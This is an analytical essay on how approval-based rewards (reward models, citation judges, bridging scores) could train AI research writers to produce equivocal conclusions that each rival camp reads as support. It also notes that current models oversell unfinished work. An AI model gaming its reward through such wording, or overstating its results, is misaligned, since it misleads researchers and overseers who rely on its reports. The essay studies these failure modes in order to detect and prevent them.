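# Honest reports of undecided evidence and conclusions worded to please opposed camps

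## One result, two ways of writing the conclusion

Evidence often fails to decide between two explanations of the same result, which philosophers of science call underdetermination. An author writing up such evidence can report that the question is open, or can equivocate by choosing wording in which supporters of each explanation will find their own view, without telling them that others will read it differently. Rival schools may accept either kind of report, so their acceptance is weak evidence of whether a report is honest or equivocal. This has become a practical problem for AI developers, who now train language models to do research and rely partly on readers' approval to do so.

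This example and its numbers are invented. Developers train a language model to refuse harmful requests. They then reword the requests without changing their harmful aim, and the model refuses 90% of the reworded ones. Two camps disagree about why. A camp is a group of researchers who share a favoured hypothesis and judge new work in its light. Camp A holds that the model learned to recognise harm (H1). Camp B holds that the model learned cues in the wording, such as the names of dangerous substances, and that enough of those cues survived the rewording to trigger refusals (H2).

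The trouble is that a model of either kind would refuse most of the reworded requests. An honest author might therefore write:

> The model refused 90% of the reworded requests. Learning to recognise harm (H1) and learning cues in the wording (H2) explain this result almost equally well, so our data do not show which occurred. Testing the model on harmful requests without the usual cues would help, since H1 predicts refusal there and H2 does not.

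An equivocal author might write:

> The model refused 90% of the reworded requests. This is consistent with meaningful generalization and underlines the role of context.

Nothing in the equivocal text is strictly false, and it sounds cautious, but each camp can read it phrase by phrase and conclude that it supports its own view.

| Phrase | What camp A hears | What camp B hears |
|---|---|---|
| "consistent with" | the modest scientific way of writing "supports" | "does not rule out", which is true of many hypotheses |
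| "meaningful" | having to do with meaning: the model responds to what a request is for | large enough to be worth reporting |
| "generalization" | a concept of harm carried over to new phrasings | a habit of refusing carried over to phrasings that share the old cues |
| "underlines" | adds weight to what camp A already argued | adds weight to what camp B already argued |
| "the role of context" | the model takes account of the situation behind a request and who might get hurt | the surrounding words trigger the refusal |

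Camp A takes the sentence to mean that the model understands what people are asking for and weighs the circumstances, which is H1. Camp B takes it to mean that refusals spread fairly far and that nearby words caused them, which is H2. Neither reading is careless, but they agree only that refusals extended beyond the original phrasings and that something about the input mattered.

The honest text is in some ways bolder than the equivocal one. Its author claims that the evidence is nearly tied, which either camp could attack, and makes a prediction that could fail. The equivocal author says almost nothing that an experiment could contradict.

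### How approval becomes a training signal

We would ask a human colleague what she meant by "context", but a language model's wording may be a product of its training, so it matters what the training rewarded.

Some research tasks have results that can be checked against a clear standard. A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof, and a program passes or fails its tests. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls these tasks "crisp". It calls a task "fuzzy" when nobody can fully specify what a good output is and reasonable experts may disagree. One of its examples of a fuzzy task is drawing a conclusion about what a research paper implies, which is the task in the refusal example. There is no answer key for whether that paper's last paragraph should conclude "H1", "H2" or "undecided".

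Developers can still train models on fuzzy tasks, and the standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, each output gets a score, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In the human-feedback version, people first compare or rate a limited number of outputs, and developers then use those judgments to train the model.

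Because human raters are slow and expensive, a second model, called the reward model, usually replaces them during training. It learns from the collected judgments to predict how raters would score a new text, and its predictions are used as the scores. Its only information about the refusal experiment comes from those judgments. If raters in both camps liked the phrase "the role of context", the reward model will give points for it.

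An endorsement reward is any training signal that rises when human or simulated raters approve of a text. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that training on such a signal optimises research to look correct to its judges, so the remaining errors are the ones those judges tend to miss. They have not measured this effect, but they point to current models that oversell unfinished work. They also note that science usually recovers from bad judgment because later experiments expose earlier mistakes, and that this works less well where hypotheses are hard to test. An equivocal conclusion would seem to make correction harder still, since a later experiment has no definite claim to contradict.

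Endorsement rewards for research already exist in several forms. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) treat citations as the research community's verdict. They built 720,341 pairs of papers matched by field and publication time, labelled the much more cited paper in each pair as the better one, and trained a judge model to pick it from titles and abstracts. The larger of their two main judges reached 82.7% accuracy on held-out pairs. It then served as the reward model for another system that proposes research ideas, rewarding each idea for beating the others sampled for the same prompt.

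Other developers try to build expert standards into the reward without asking an expert to judge every output. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes using models to extract research goals and grading rubrics from expert-written documents, because expert curation is expensive. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), Li, Jin and colleagues likewise train the prose of research agents against rubrics aligned with human experts. A rubric could in principle require the author to name the rival explanations, but a given rubric may not.

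### Whose approval?

Citation counts combine all camps, so if camp A is much larger than camp B, a paper that camp A cites heavily and camp B ignores can beat a paper that both cite a fair amount. Picking one expert doesn't help either, as a project on individual research taste shows. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had two PhD researchers and three language models each rate 2,000 research ideas, and trained a separate reward model on each rater's scores. The reward model trained on one PhD researcher's ratings put pairs of ideas in that researcher's order about 80% of the time. The one trained on ratings from the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 matched the same researcher's order about 46% of the time, slightly below chance.

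The two PhD researchers were much closer to each other (each one's reward model predicted the other's preferences about 75% of the time) and didn't belong to rival schools, so the result shows only that the choice of rater can matter a great deal. A reward model trained on camp A's ratings rather than camp B's would presumably favour write-ups that lean towards H1.

Before TIGER's reward model scores an idea, another model rewrites it in neutral language while preserving the scientific content, so that persuasive phrasing alone doesn't raise the score. Gu and colleagues also subtract points when a text presents expected outcomes as established results. These measures probably wouldn't catch the equivocal conclusion, which is already neutral in tone and doesn't overstate anything on its face. The rewriting model would have to leave "the role of context" as it stands or choose a reading for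 it, and only choosing a reading would expose the problem.

A designer who wants to avoid favouring one school can instead require approval from both. A bridging score measures endorsement this way, and is high only if opposed groups both approve. The simplest version takes the lower of the two approval rates. Suppose a text that declares H1 proven wins approval from 95% of camp A and 15% of camp B, and the panel has four raters from camp A for every one from camp B. The text looks like a success by overall approval, which is 79%, but its bridging score is 15%.

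*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) describes an early rule similar to this one. Its reward model predicted how much a person would agree with a candidate statement, given a question and that person's opinion. The system generated 16 candidates and ranked them with a welfare function that could be adjusted between two extremes, average agreement and the agreement of whoever agreed least. At the second extreme, the ranking is close to the lower-of-two rule.

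The best-known bridging score in use belongs to Community Notes, the programme on X (formerly Twitter) in which volunteers write and rate short corrections to misleading posts. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, which was the programme's earlier name, explain how it works without sorting anybody into camps in advance. The algorithm predicts the rating that user $u$ gives to note $n$ as

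$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u \cdot f_n .$$

Here $\mu$ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, $i_u$ is this rater's generosity, and $f_u \cdot f_n$ measures how well the rater's viewpoint matches the note's slant. The note's score is $i_n$, the helpfulness that viewpoint and generosity don't explain. The fitting procedure penalizes large values of $\mu$, $i_u$ and $i_n$ five times as heavily as large viewpoint factors, so it attributes approval to shared viewpoint where possible. A note reaches the threshold for public display (0.40 in the 2022 version) only when raters who differ in viewpoint find it helpful.

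There is decent evidence that the bridging method can select good text and not merely agreeable text. The programme's earlier rule published a note once 84% of its ratings were "helpful". In a December 2021 survey, people who saw notes chosen by that rule were 22% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw no note, compared with 41% for notes chosen by the bridging method. A larger survey the following April put the bridging method's effect at about 26%, and Twitter's own staff ran both surveys, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. More importantly, those notes supply facts and sources about a particular post, whereas in the refusal experiment no further source settles whether H1 or H2 is true.

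In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) write that a high score for approval across a divide requires only that people react positively, even if they disagree about the facts. They worry that puppy videos would win such approval without improving political debate, and they list what "bridging-bait" would look like as an open question. The equivocal conclusion about the refusal experiment is plausibly an example of bridging-bait in research prose.

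The step from choosing finished texts to training the writer is short. Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed it for Community Notes in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*. In their proposal, a reward model predicts how various types of users would rate a note, and the system combines these predictions into an expected value of $i_n$, which serves as the reward. They warned that a writer trained naively in this way would soon settle on a safe, bland style, which they call "optimally inoffensive". Readers in every camp learn equally little from a bland text, which is a slightly different failing from equivocation, where each camp finds something it wants to hear. A reward that rises with approval from both sides doesn't inherently discourage either.

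Language models already write for this kind of audience on a large scale. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that one automated writer produced 52% of the notes that earned "helpful" status and were shown publicly in June 2026. One of its two writing models had extra training on what people had previously found helpful, and the bridging algorithm determined which notes the public saw. These notes are corrections to social media posts, not research conclusions, and Miller and colleagues don't examine whether the wording is equivocal.

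### Three questions

The refusal experiment could be put into a similar arrangement, in which a model writes the conclusion, raters from camps A and B read it, and the reward is the lower of the two camps' approval rates. The honest conclusion may score well, but the equivocal one may score higher because readers can approve of it without accepting that the rival account fits the data just as well as their own.

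If both camps are willing to sign both texts, a reader can't tell the texts apart by the score. The reader would have to check what each camp takes the text to claim, and whether the evidence is as evenly balanced as an honest author would report.

It is also unclear whether the equivocal text counts as *strategic* when nobody intended it to be equivocal. The designer wanted fairness between schools. The raters sincerely agreed with the sentence they approved, each on their own reading. The model may not have aimed to mislead anyone, but it could have used the phrase "the role of context" because similar phrases won approval during training. Some people will reserve the word "strategic" for authors with a plan, and others will think the history of rewards is enough.

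To fix this, a developer could subtract points for ambiguous wording, which would remove "consistent with meaningful generalization". The replacement might be the honest conclusion, but it might also be "the model learned to recognise harm", which is clear but claims much more than the result supports, because H2 predicts that result almost as well. A crude penalty could even lower the honest author's score, because the honest text contains the words "do not decide".

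## Ambiguous wording and undecided evidence

A developer who wants to penalize equivocation but not honest uncertainty needs to know how the two differ. Ordinary English is little help, because people call both "ambiguous". Words are ambiguous when they have more than one meaning, and people call evidence ambiguous when it fits more than one explanation. An author can fix ambiguous words by rewriting the sentence, but the results of the refusal experiment fit both H1 and H2 however the author words them.

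### Unclear sentences

Philosophers of language reserve "ambiguity" for words and phrases with several distinct meanings, such as "bat". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) distinguishes this from vagueness and underspecification. "Bald" has one meaning but is vague, because some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not. *Vagueness*, in the same encyclopedia, defines vague terms by such borderline cases. Underspecification is a missing detail. If a man with three sisters says he will visit "one of my sisters", his meaning is clear, but he hasn't specified which sister.

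The equivocal conclusion about the refusal experiment has all of these defects. "Context" is ambiguous, as the camps' different readings of it suggest. Gillon's *Ambiguity, generality, and indeterminacy* (1990) discusses the well-known test by contradiction, by which an expression is ambiguous if somebody could truthfully both affirm and deny it of the same situation. If H2 is right, somebody could truthfully say that context triggers the refusals, meaning the nearby words, and also that it doesn't, meaning who is asking and why.

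"Meaningful" is ambiguous in the same way. For readers who take it to mean "large enough to matter", it is also vague, because nobody has specified how large that is. "Generalization" is underspecified. Both camps use it for behaviour that carries over from familiar cases to new ones, but the equivocal author doesn't say what carried over, so each camp supplies its own answer.

Readers often fill such gaps without noticing. The encyclopedia's entry on ambiguity gives the example of someone who orders filet mignon without saying whether it should be cooked. If a restaurant served it raw, he would protest that this wasn't what he meant, but at the butcher's he would expect it raw. The order means the same thing in both places, and the setting supplies the rest. Belonging to a camp plausibly has the same effect as being in the restaurant, making one way of completing "generalization" feel like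 part of what the author wrote.

From here on, a sentence is semantically ambiguous if competent readers can take it to make different claims. This covers vague terms, terms with several meanings, and missing details that readers fill in differently without realizing it. It doesn't cover details that readers know are missing. For example, the American policy of "strategic ambiguity" towards Taiwan is, as the encyclopedia points out, a policy of not being specific, and most people who follow the subject know that something has been left open.

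Even the honest conclusion uses the word "harmful", which *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) gives as an example of a term that is both ambiguous and vague. It can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and even after a reader settles on emotional harm, whether the word applies will be unclear in some cases. Two members of camp A could therefore accept H1 and still disagree about what the model learned. This matters little for the honest conclusion as long as the developers test the model on requests that everyone would call harmful, because the camps' dispute is about harm versus cues. Semantic ambiguity becomes a serious problem when the possible readings give opposite answers to the reader's question.

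### Clear words about an open question

Underdetermination is a relation between evidence and hypotheses, and it can remain even when the wording is perfectly precise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* begins with the example of a shopper who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. An onlooker who knows this can rule out six oranges, but can't tell whether the shopper bought one orange and eight apples or two oranges and six apples. Defining "orange" more carefully wouldn't help the onlooker, who needs to see the receipt or look in the bag.

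Some philosophers of language also say that a sentence "under-determines" a detail it leaves out. In what follows, underdetermination always concerns what the evidence can decide.

The refusal experiment is a case of contrastive underdetermination, in which one body of evidence supports two or more rival hypotheses. Some cases may be permanent. Newton's physics makes the same predictions whether the universe as a whole is at rest or moves at a constant velocity, so no observation could separate those two hypotheses. The dispute between camps A and B looks temporary, because the developers could try the harmful requests that the honest author proposed, which lack the usual cues.

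Suppose they did, and the model refused nearly all of them. The evidence would then strongly favour H1, but an author could still report it unclearly.

| | After the new test, which strongly favours H1 | After the original experiment, which leaves H1 and H2 nearly tied |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear wording** | "The model refused harmful requests that contained none of the usual cues, so it probably learned to recognise harm." | "H1 and H2 explain the refusals almost equally well, so our data do not show which occurred." |
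| **Unclear wording** | "The new test again underlines the role of context." | "The result is consistent with meaningful generalization." |

The author who writes about "the role of context" after the new test has an answer and is keeping it from the reader. Authors can therefore equivocate even when the evidence settles the question, although equivocation is easier to defend when it doesn't. An author who wrote "consistent with meaningful generalization" after the original experiment could defend the phrase by correctly pointing out that the data don't settle the matter.

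### Two senses of "consistent with"

"Consistent with" is the hardest phrase in the equivocal conclusion to object to, because careful scientists use it all the time. The philosopher Larry Laudan found a similar looseness in arguments about underdetermination itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he noticed that people who say a theory can be "reconciled with the evidence" may mean any of four claims of very different strength: that the theory and the evidence don't contradict each other, that the theory entails the evidence, that it explains the evidence, or that the evidence supports it as well as it supports any rival. Laudan complained that his opponents defended the weak claims and then drew dramatic conclusions about science that only the strong ones would justify.

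In the weak sense, "consistent with H1" means that the refusal experiment's result doesn't rule H1 out. Hardly any result would, because a model that recognises harm might recognise it imperfectly. Even a refusal rate of 40% would be consistent with H1 in this sense. In the strong sense, which is how camp A takes the phrase, it means that the result gives us a reason to prefer H1.

In the weak sense, a finding can also be consistent with two opposed views. In *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization* (2025), Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues give the example of a scientific study that supports the use of vaccines. The study is consistent with the view that vaccines are safe and scientists are honest, and also with the view that vaccines are unsafe and scientists manipulate their data to promote them. Both claims of consistency are true, but a reader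 can't learn from either how far the study should change anyone's mind.

What the reader needs to know is how probable the result would be under each hypothesis.

### The law of likelihood

Ian Hacking gave this idea a precise form in 1965, as the law of likelihood. Write $E$ for the evidence. According to the law, $E$ supports H1 over H2 if and only if

$$P(E \mid H_1) > P(E \mid H_2).$$

Many supporters add that the likelihood ratio, which is the first probability divided by the second, measures how strongly $E$ favours H1. The statistician and geneticist A. W. F. Edwards built an account of scientific inference on likelihood in a 1972 book. Hacking reviewed it that year and called Edwards the first scientist to write a systematic monograph in favour of this approach. Later defenders include Richard Royall and Elliott Sober.

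The law is comparative, so the claim that the refusal rate supports H1 has meaning under it only when a rival hypothesis is named. An author who follows the law can't write "consistent with H1" without naming the rival.

Let $E$ be a refusal rate of about 90% or more on the reworded requests, and suppose that

$$P(E \mid H_1) = 0.8 \quad\text{and}\quad P(E \mid H_2) = 0.6.$$

The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.6, or 4/3, so the result favours H1 slightly. The law itself is silent about what anyone should believe. For that we need Bayes' rule, which tells each reader to multiply the odds they gave H1 over H2 before the experiment by the likelihood ratio:

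$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)} \times \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}.$$

Members of camp A start out 75% confident in H1, which is odds of 3 to 1. Multiplying by 4/3 gives 4 to 1, or 80%. Members of camp B start at 25%, or 1 to 3. For them the same multiplication gives 4 to 9, or about 31%. (Both calculations assume that H1 and H2 are the only possibilities.)

The equivocal author gives no likelihood ratio, so each camp has to read one into the text. Suppose each camp thinks the author is reporting evidence that favours its own side by a factor of 4. Camp A's odds on H1 then rise from 3:1 to 12:1, and camp B's fall from 1:3 to 1:12.

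| | Confidence in H1 before | After the honest report | After the equivocal report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camp A | 75% | 80% | 92% |
| Camp B | 25% | 31% | 8% |

The honest report narrows the gap between the camps only slightly, from 50 percentage points to about 49. But it moves both camps in the same direction, towards a hypothesis that camp B dislikes. The equivocal report widens the gap to about 85 points and leaves each camp more pleased with itself.

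Critics of the law include Hacking himself, who came to doubt whether a ratio of a given size means the same thing in every application. A ratio of 4 in a refusal experiment, for example, might be weaker evidence than a ratio of 4 in genetics. Vieland (2016) traces this doubt to Hacking's review of Edwards, and in *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* she accepts the problem but argues that proper calibration could solve it. The problem matters less when comparing camps A and B, because they are reading about the same experiment and need only agree on its ratio.

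Error Statistics' *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014) makes a more troublesome complaint, that defenders tend to confine the law to simple statistical hypotheses, which assign a definite probability to each possible result. "The model learned to recognise harm" doesn't assign these probabilities. The figure of 0.8 has to come from somebody's judgment about how well such a model would recognise harm in unfamiliar phrasing, and another expert might say 0.7.

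People can also cheat by tailoring a hypothesis to the data. The hypothesis that this model was bound to refuse exactly the requests it refused gives the result a probability of 1, which is higher than the probability under H1 or H2. Hardly anyone would believe this hypothesis, because it seemed extremely improbable beforehand. That is a good reason to separate what the evidence favours from what to believe.

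### When readers move in opposite directions

If two readers use the same likelihood ratio and H1 and H2 are the only options, their confidence can't move in opposite directions, however much they disagreed to begin with. A ratio above 1 raises everyone's odds on H1 and a ratio below 1 lowers them, except for readers who were already certain. So if camp A becomes more confident in H1 after reading a report and camp B becomes less confident, they must have used different ratios. Different ratios can have causes other than the author's wording, so opposite shifts don't prove equivocation.

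In *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) imagine two spectators who glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Both can see that white is ahead. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that he is the stronger player, while Bob thinks Smith is playing black and concludes that Jones is stronger. The position on the board is clear, and neither spectator has reasoned badly.

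They show that the same data can move readers' beliefs in opposite directions when some other factor affects the data without acting through the hypothesis, and the readers hold different beliefs about that factor. In the chess game, the factor is who has the white pieces. Another example uses two conflicting studies of whether the death penalty deters crime. Alice is 80% confident that it does, and also 80% confident that most experts disagree with her. She assumes that studies find the truth 90% of the time if the expert consensus is correct, but only 50% of the time, because of bias, if the consensus is wrong. Bob makes the same assumptions about studies, but he doubts deterrence and thinks most experts believe in it.

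Conflicting results are more likely when a field's consensus is wrong. Alice therefore takes the conflict as a sign that the experts are mistaken, and since she thinks they oppose her, she becomes more confident in deterrence. With these numbers, her confidence rises from 80% to about 88%, while Bob's, by the same reasoning, falls from 20% to about 12%. Jern and colleagues claim only that the results of such studies can't rule out that real participants reasoned this way. When they assigned probabilities at random to three causal structures that permit divergence, readers diverged in 5% to 12% of cases, so the effect doesn't depend on carefully chosen numbers.

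The same thing could happen with an honest report of the refusal experiment. Suppose both camps read every reworded request. Camp A judges that the rewording removed most of the cues and left the harmful aims obvious, so it puts the probability of the result at 0.9 if H1 is true and 0.3 if H2 is true, a ratio of 3. Camp B judges that most of the cues survived and that the new phrasing somewhat obscured the aims, so it puts the probabilities at 0.7 and 0.9, a ratio of 7/9, which favours H2. Camp A's confidence in H1 would rise from 75% to 90%, and camp B's would fall from 25% to about 21%.

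An author who thought the two assumptions about the rewording equally likely would average the probabilities and get 0.8 and 0.6, the figures we began with. Even if she reported the ratio of 4/3 as plainly as possible, the camps could still move apart.

This is a version of the Duhem-Quine thesis in the philosophy of science. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued that a hypothesis has no observable consequences on its own. To derive a prediction, scientists have to add assumptions about their instruments and the surrounding conditions, and if the prediction fails, the hypothesis or any of those assumptions could be wrong. His best-known example is an experiment by Foucault on the speed of light. The theory that light consists of particles implied that light would travel faster in water than in air, and Foucault's experiment indicated the opposite. Duhem replied that this result counted against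 the whole set of assumptions behind the prediction, not specifically against the idea that light consists of particles. W. V. O. Quine later extended the argument from physics to all our beliefs.

Blaming an auxiliary assumption isn't always evasive. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets and discovered Neptune. When Mercury strayed from its predicted orbit, they looked for another planet, Vulcan, which didn't exist. If the model refuses harmful requests that seem to contain no cues, camp B may reply that the testers overlooked some. Those cues could exist, as Neptune did, or not, like Vulcan. The reply would be more convincing if camp B named the cues.

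The law of likelihood still holds in a more modest form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* recommends labeling each likelihood to show whose it is when people disagree on its value. The law then holds for each person separately. Its strictest defenders apply it only where the likelihoods are completely objective, which would probably exclude the refusal experiment.

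H1 and H2 may not be the only possibilities. Duhem also raised this problem when he asked whether light might be neither particles nor waves. Consider H3, the hypothesis that the model refuses almost every request, harmful or not, and suppose that it makes the result 95% probable. A reader who starts with 25% on H1, 15% on H2 and 60% on H3 ends with about 23% on H1, because the result favours H3 even more. A reader who starts with 75%, 20% and 5% rises to about 78% on H1. The two readers move in opposite directions on H1 even though they agree about every likelihood, but for both of them the odds of H1 against H2 rise by a factor of 4/3.

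Broad hypotheses with several variants cause a similar problem. In an example from Gelpí and colleagues, a patient has one of two types of disease, and each type has two variants. Two doctors see the same pair of test results and agree on how accurate the test is. One goes from 35% to 17% confident in the first type and the other goes from 65% to 83%, purely because they began with different views about which variants are common. (When Gelpí and colleagues gave this task to real people, they diverged less than the ideal reasoner would.)

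H3 is at least a definite hypothesis, whereas nobody can say how probable the result would be under "some explanation that no one has thought of". An honest author can still report the ratio of the result's probabilities under H1 and H2, but she should be wary of turning that ratio into a probability for either hypothesis.

A revised criterion might consider only movements that readers could have predicted. Dorst points out in *Rational Polarization* that, on standard Bayesian assumptions, your present opinion must already equal your best estimate of your future rational opinion. Camp B may therefore move towards H2 after a particular result, but it can't rationally expect in advance that the next report will push it towards H2. If both camps become more convinced after every report, whatever the experiment found, something has gone wrong by that standard, though the cause may be biased readers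 rather than the wording. Dorst rejects the standard assumptions and argues that predictable polarization can be rational.

The criterion can also miss equivocation. Suppose camp A reads "consistent with" as "supports" and becomes more confident in H1, while camp B reads it as "does not rule out" and doesn't change its confidence. The camps' views haven't moved in opposite directions, but they have read the same sentence as different claims.

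### Asking for a restatement

All these difficulties arise from inferring what readers took the author to claim from what they came to believe. It is simpler to ask readers directly. Before asking either camp what it now believes about H1, a tester can ask its members to restate the author's conclusion in their own words, and to say which hypothesis the author thinks the result favours and by how much. Each camp can then say whether the other's restatement is fair to the text.

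Both camps should restate the honest report's conclusion as something like "the author thinks the two explanations are nearly tied". Camp A may add that it is now 90% confident in H1, and camp B that it is only 21% confident. Because the restatements match, the tester knows to look for the source of the disagreement outside the author's conclusion, and discussing what the rewording did to the cues would soon reveal it. For the equivocal report, camp A might write that the author found the model weighing the circumstances of a request, and camp B that the author found nearby words triggering the refusals. The tester can then tell that the camps read the report differently without knowing what either camp believes.

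The order of the questions probably matters, because readers who have just defended an opinion may be inclined to find it in the text. If members of both camps write "context plays an important role", they have only repeated the ambiguity. To prevent this, a tester can forbid the author's key words or ask each reader to describe a result that would prove the author wrong. A member of camp A might answer that the author would be wrong if the model ignored who was asking and why, while a member of camp B would consider that result compatible with the author's claim.

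Different restatements don't always mean that the text is ambiguous, since some readers are careless. Bach (1998), in *Ambiguity*, warns philosophers against gratuitous claims of ambiguity, and the warning applies here too. Ambiguity is better supported when several competent readers in each camp restate the text as others in their camp do, but differently from the other camp, than when one reader gives an odd restatement. With enough restatements, a researcher could quantify this pattern.

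This test does not catch overclaims, meaning conclusions stated more strongly than the evidence supports. Members of both camps would restate "the model learned to recognise harm" in much the same way, even though camp B would be right to object to it. To catch an overclaim, somebody has to check whether the experiment's result is almost as probable under H2.

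## Models of writing for two audiences and of selection for ambiguity

Asking readers for restatements can show that a text is equivocal, but it doesn't explain why anyone would write one. Economists have for decades studied the related problem of when two audiences should believe an informed person with interests of her own. They call her messages cheap talk if she gives up nothing to send them, they bind nobody, and the audience can't verify them. A research paper isn't all cheap talk, because readers can check a reported refusal rate, but the sentence that interprets the rate is close to it.

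### An author and two camps

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) gives the standard model. A sender knows which of two states the world is in. Two receivers know only the probability $\pi$ of state 1. Each receiver chooses between two actions and gains by choosing the one that fits the state. The sender's payoff is the sum of two parts, one depending on each receiver's action.

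To apply this to the refusal experiment, suppose the author has now tested the language model on harmful requests without the usual cues, and nobody else has seen the data. The data favour H1 in state 1 and H2 in state 2. Each camp is about to build its next project on one of the hypotheses and wants to choose the right one. The author's payoffs are as follows.

| | Data favour H1 | Data favour H2 |
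|---|---|---|
| Camp A backs the right hypothesis | $v_1$ | $v_2$ |
| Camp B backs the right hypothesis | $w_1$ | $w_2$ |
| A camp backs the wrong hypothesis | 0 | 0 |

Farrell and Gibbons set the payoff from a wrong choice to zero, because only differences between payoffs matter. If $v_1$ is negative, the author would rather mislead camp A when the data favour H1.

One equilibrium always exists, in which the author's words carry no information. If the camps ignore her, she has no reason to be informative, and if she is uninformative, they are right to ignore her. A truthful equilibrium exists only if she has no incentive to lie in either state. When she writes privately to camp A, this requires $v_1$ and $v_2$ to be positive. When she publishes, a lie misleads both camps at once, so the condition is

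$$v_1 + w_1 \ge 0 \quad\text{and}\quad v_2 + w_2 \ge 0.$$

Suppose an author wants goodwill from two camps. She gets 20 points from a camp that backs its favourite hypothesis if the hypothesis turns out to be right and 10 if it turns out to be wrong, but none from a camp that gives up its favourite. In a private letter to camp A, she would say that the data support its favourite, H1, whatever they showed, because she would then get 20 or 10 points instead of none. Camp A knows this and ignores the letter, and camp B ignores its own letter for the same reason.

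Now she has to publish one conclusion for everybody, and the data favour H1. If she tells the truth, camp A backs H1 and gives her 20 points, while camp B abandons H2 and gives her nothing. If she lies, camp A abandons H1 and gives her nothing, while camp B wrongly backs H2 and gives her 10. The truth earns her more points, and by symmetry the same is true when the data favour H2. Both camps can therefore believe her public conclusion, although neither could believe one she gave it in private. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline, and suggest that a politician addressing liberals and conservatives together may be in the same position.

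In the table's notation, this author has $v_1 = 20$, $v_2 = -10$, $w_1 = -10$ and $w_2 = 20$, so both sums are 10. Battaglini and Makarov (2010), in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, ran a game with the same structure in a laboratory, and senders' truthfulness mostly rose and fell as the theory predicts. The numbers for the four remaining cases come from their other games, in which the author's gain doesn't depend on the state.

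| Case | Gain if camp A is right | Gain if camp B is right | Total | Credible in private? | Credible in public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 10 | 25 | 35 | to both | yes |
| One-sided discipline | 25 | −15 | 10 | to camp A | yes |
| Subversion | 10 | −15 | −5 | to camp A | no |
| No communication | −15 | −20 | −35 | to neither | no |

One-sided discipline might arise when the author collaborates with camp A and competes with camp B for grants. She would like to mislead camp B, but she can't do so in public without also misleading her collaborators, which would hurt her more than misleading camp B would help. If the collaboration matters less to her (10 points instead of 25), camp B's presence subverts her relationship with camp A. Camp A could have trusted a private letter, but it can't trust the published paper. Letters of recommendation are a familiar example, since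 a writer may be less candid if the candidate will read the letter.

An author who would be honest with each camp separately will also be honest with both together, because two positive incentives for honesty have a positive sum. This guarantee can fail when the sender has three possible types. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, found such cases, in which private messages inform the receivers but no public message is credible. Research conclusions probably need at least three states, because the data can favour H1, favour H2, or leave the two nearly tied. Farrell and Gibbons mention that a sender with three states may reveal one and lump the others together. For example, an author might report clearly when the data favour H2 but use the same phrase for "undecided" and "favours H1".

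Later work is fairly favorable to public messages. In *How to talk to multiple audiences*, Goltsman and Pavlov (2011) found that a sender prefers public messages to private ones when the receivers' average bias is low and the receivers are sufficiently polarized. In *Going Public*, Du, Li and Xu (2026) studied a project that goes ahead only if enough people accept it, which is probably the closest setting to a bridging score. They found that public messages can bring about any outcome that private messages can.

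### When an empty message pays best

An author rewarded for both camps' reactions to the same text has to address them in public. This may encourage honesty, but an author who wants to please can instead publish something uninformative.

Each camp would then do what it was going to do anyway. If camp A backs H1 and camp B backs H2, the camp that is right gives her 20 points and the other gives her 10. She gets 30 points in total, compared with 20 for telling the truth.

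Farrell and Gibbons call a game "incoherent" when uninformed receivers would act as if they believed opposite things. In their example, a boss knows which of two employees will be promoted and wants both to stay. If he tells them, the one who won't be promoted leaves, so he does better by keeping it to himself.

Their receivers share the same prior, so the difference in behaviour has to come from what each stands to lose. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be camp A's gains from choosing correctly in states 1 and 2, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ be camp B's. Without information, camp A backs H1 and camp B backs H2 if

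$$\frac{x_2}{x_1+x_2} < \pi < \frac{y_2}{y_1+y_2}.$$

Suppose $\pi$ is 1/2, and each camp would lose three times as much by wrongly giving up its favoured hypothesis as by wrongly sticking with it. The two bounds are then 1/4 and 3/4, and the condition holds. The camps in the refusal experiment don't need unequal stakes, because they start 75% and 25% confident in H1.

The truthful equilibrium still exists in this game, but there is less reason to expect it. Farrell and Gibbons argue that in coherent games, a sender stuck in an uninformative equilibrium could interrupt it by explaining why she has no motive to lie. An author in this game won't do that, because being inscrutable earns her 30 points.

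### Readers who fill the gaps

The uninformative message in Farrell and Gibbons's game affects readers differently from the phrase "consistent with meaningful generalization". In the game, a message can mean "state 1", "state 2" or "no information", and in equilibrium both receivers know which. They would recognise an empty conclusion, so camp A would stay at 75% and camp B at 25%, and neither would think that the author had taken its side. The game can explain why an author withholds information, but not how she gets two camps to take contradictory claims from one sentence.

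Kellner and Le Quement write in *Modes of ambiguous communication* that ambiguous language "arguably lacks a theoretical explanation" in economics, because the models presented as studying it actually produce vagueness.

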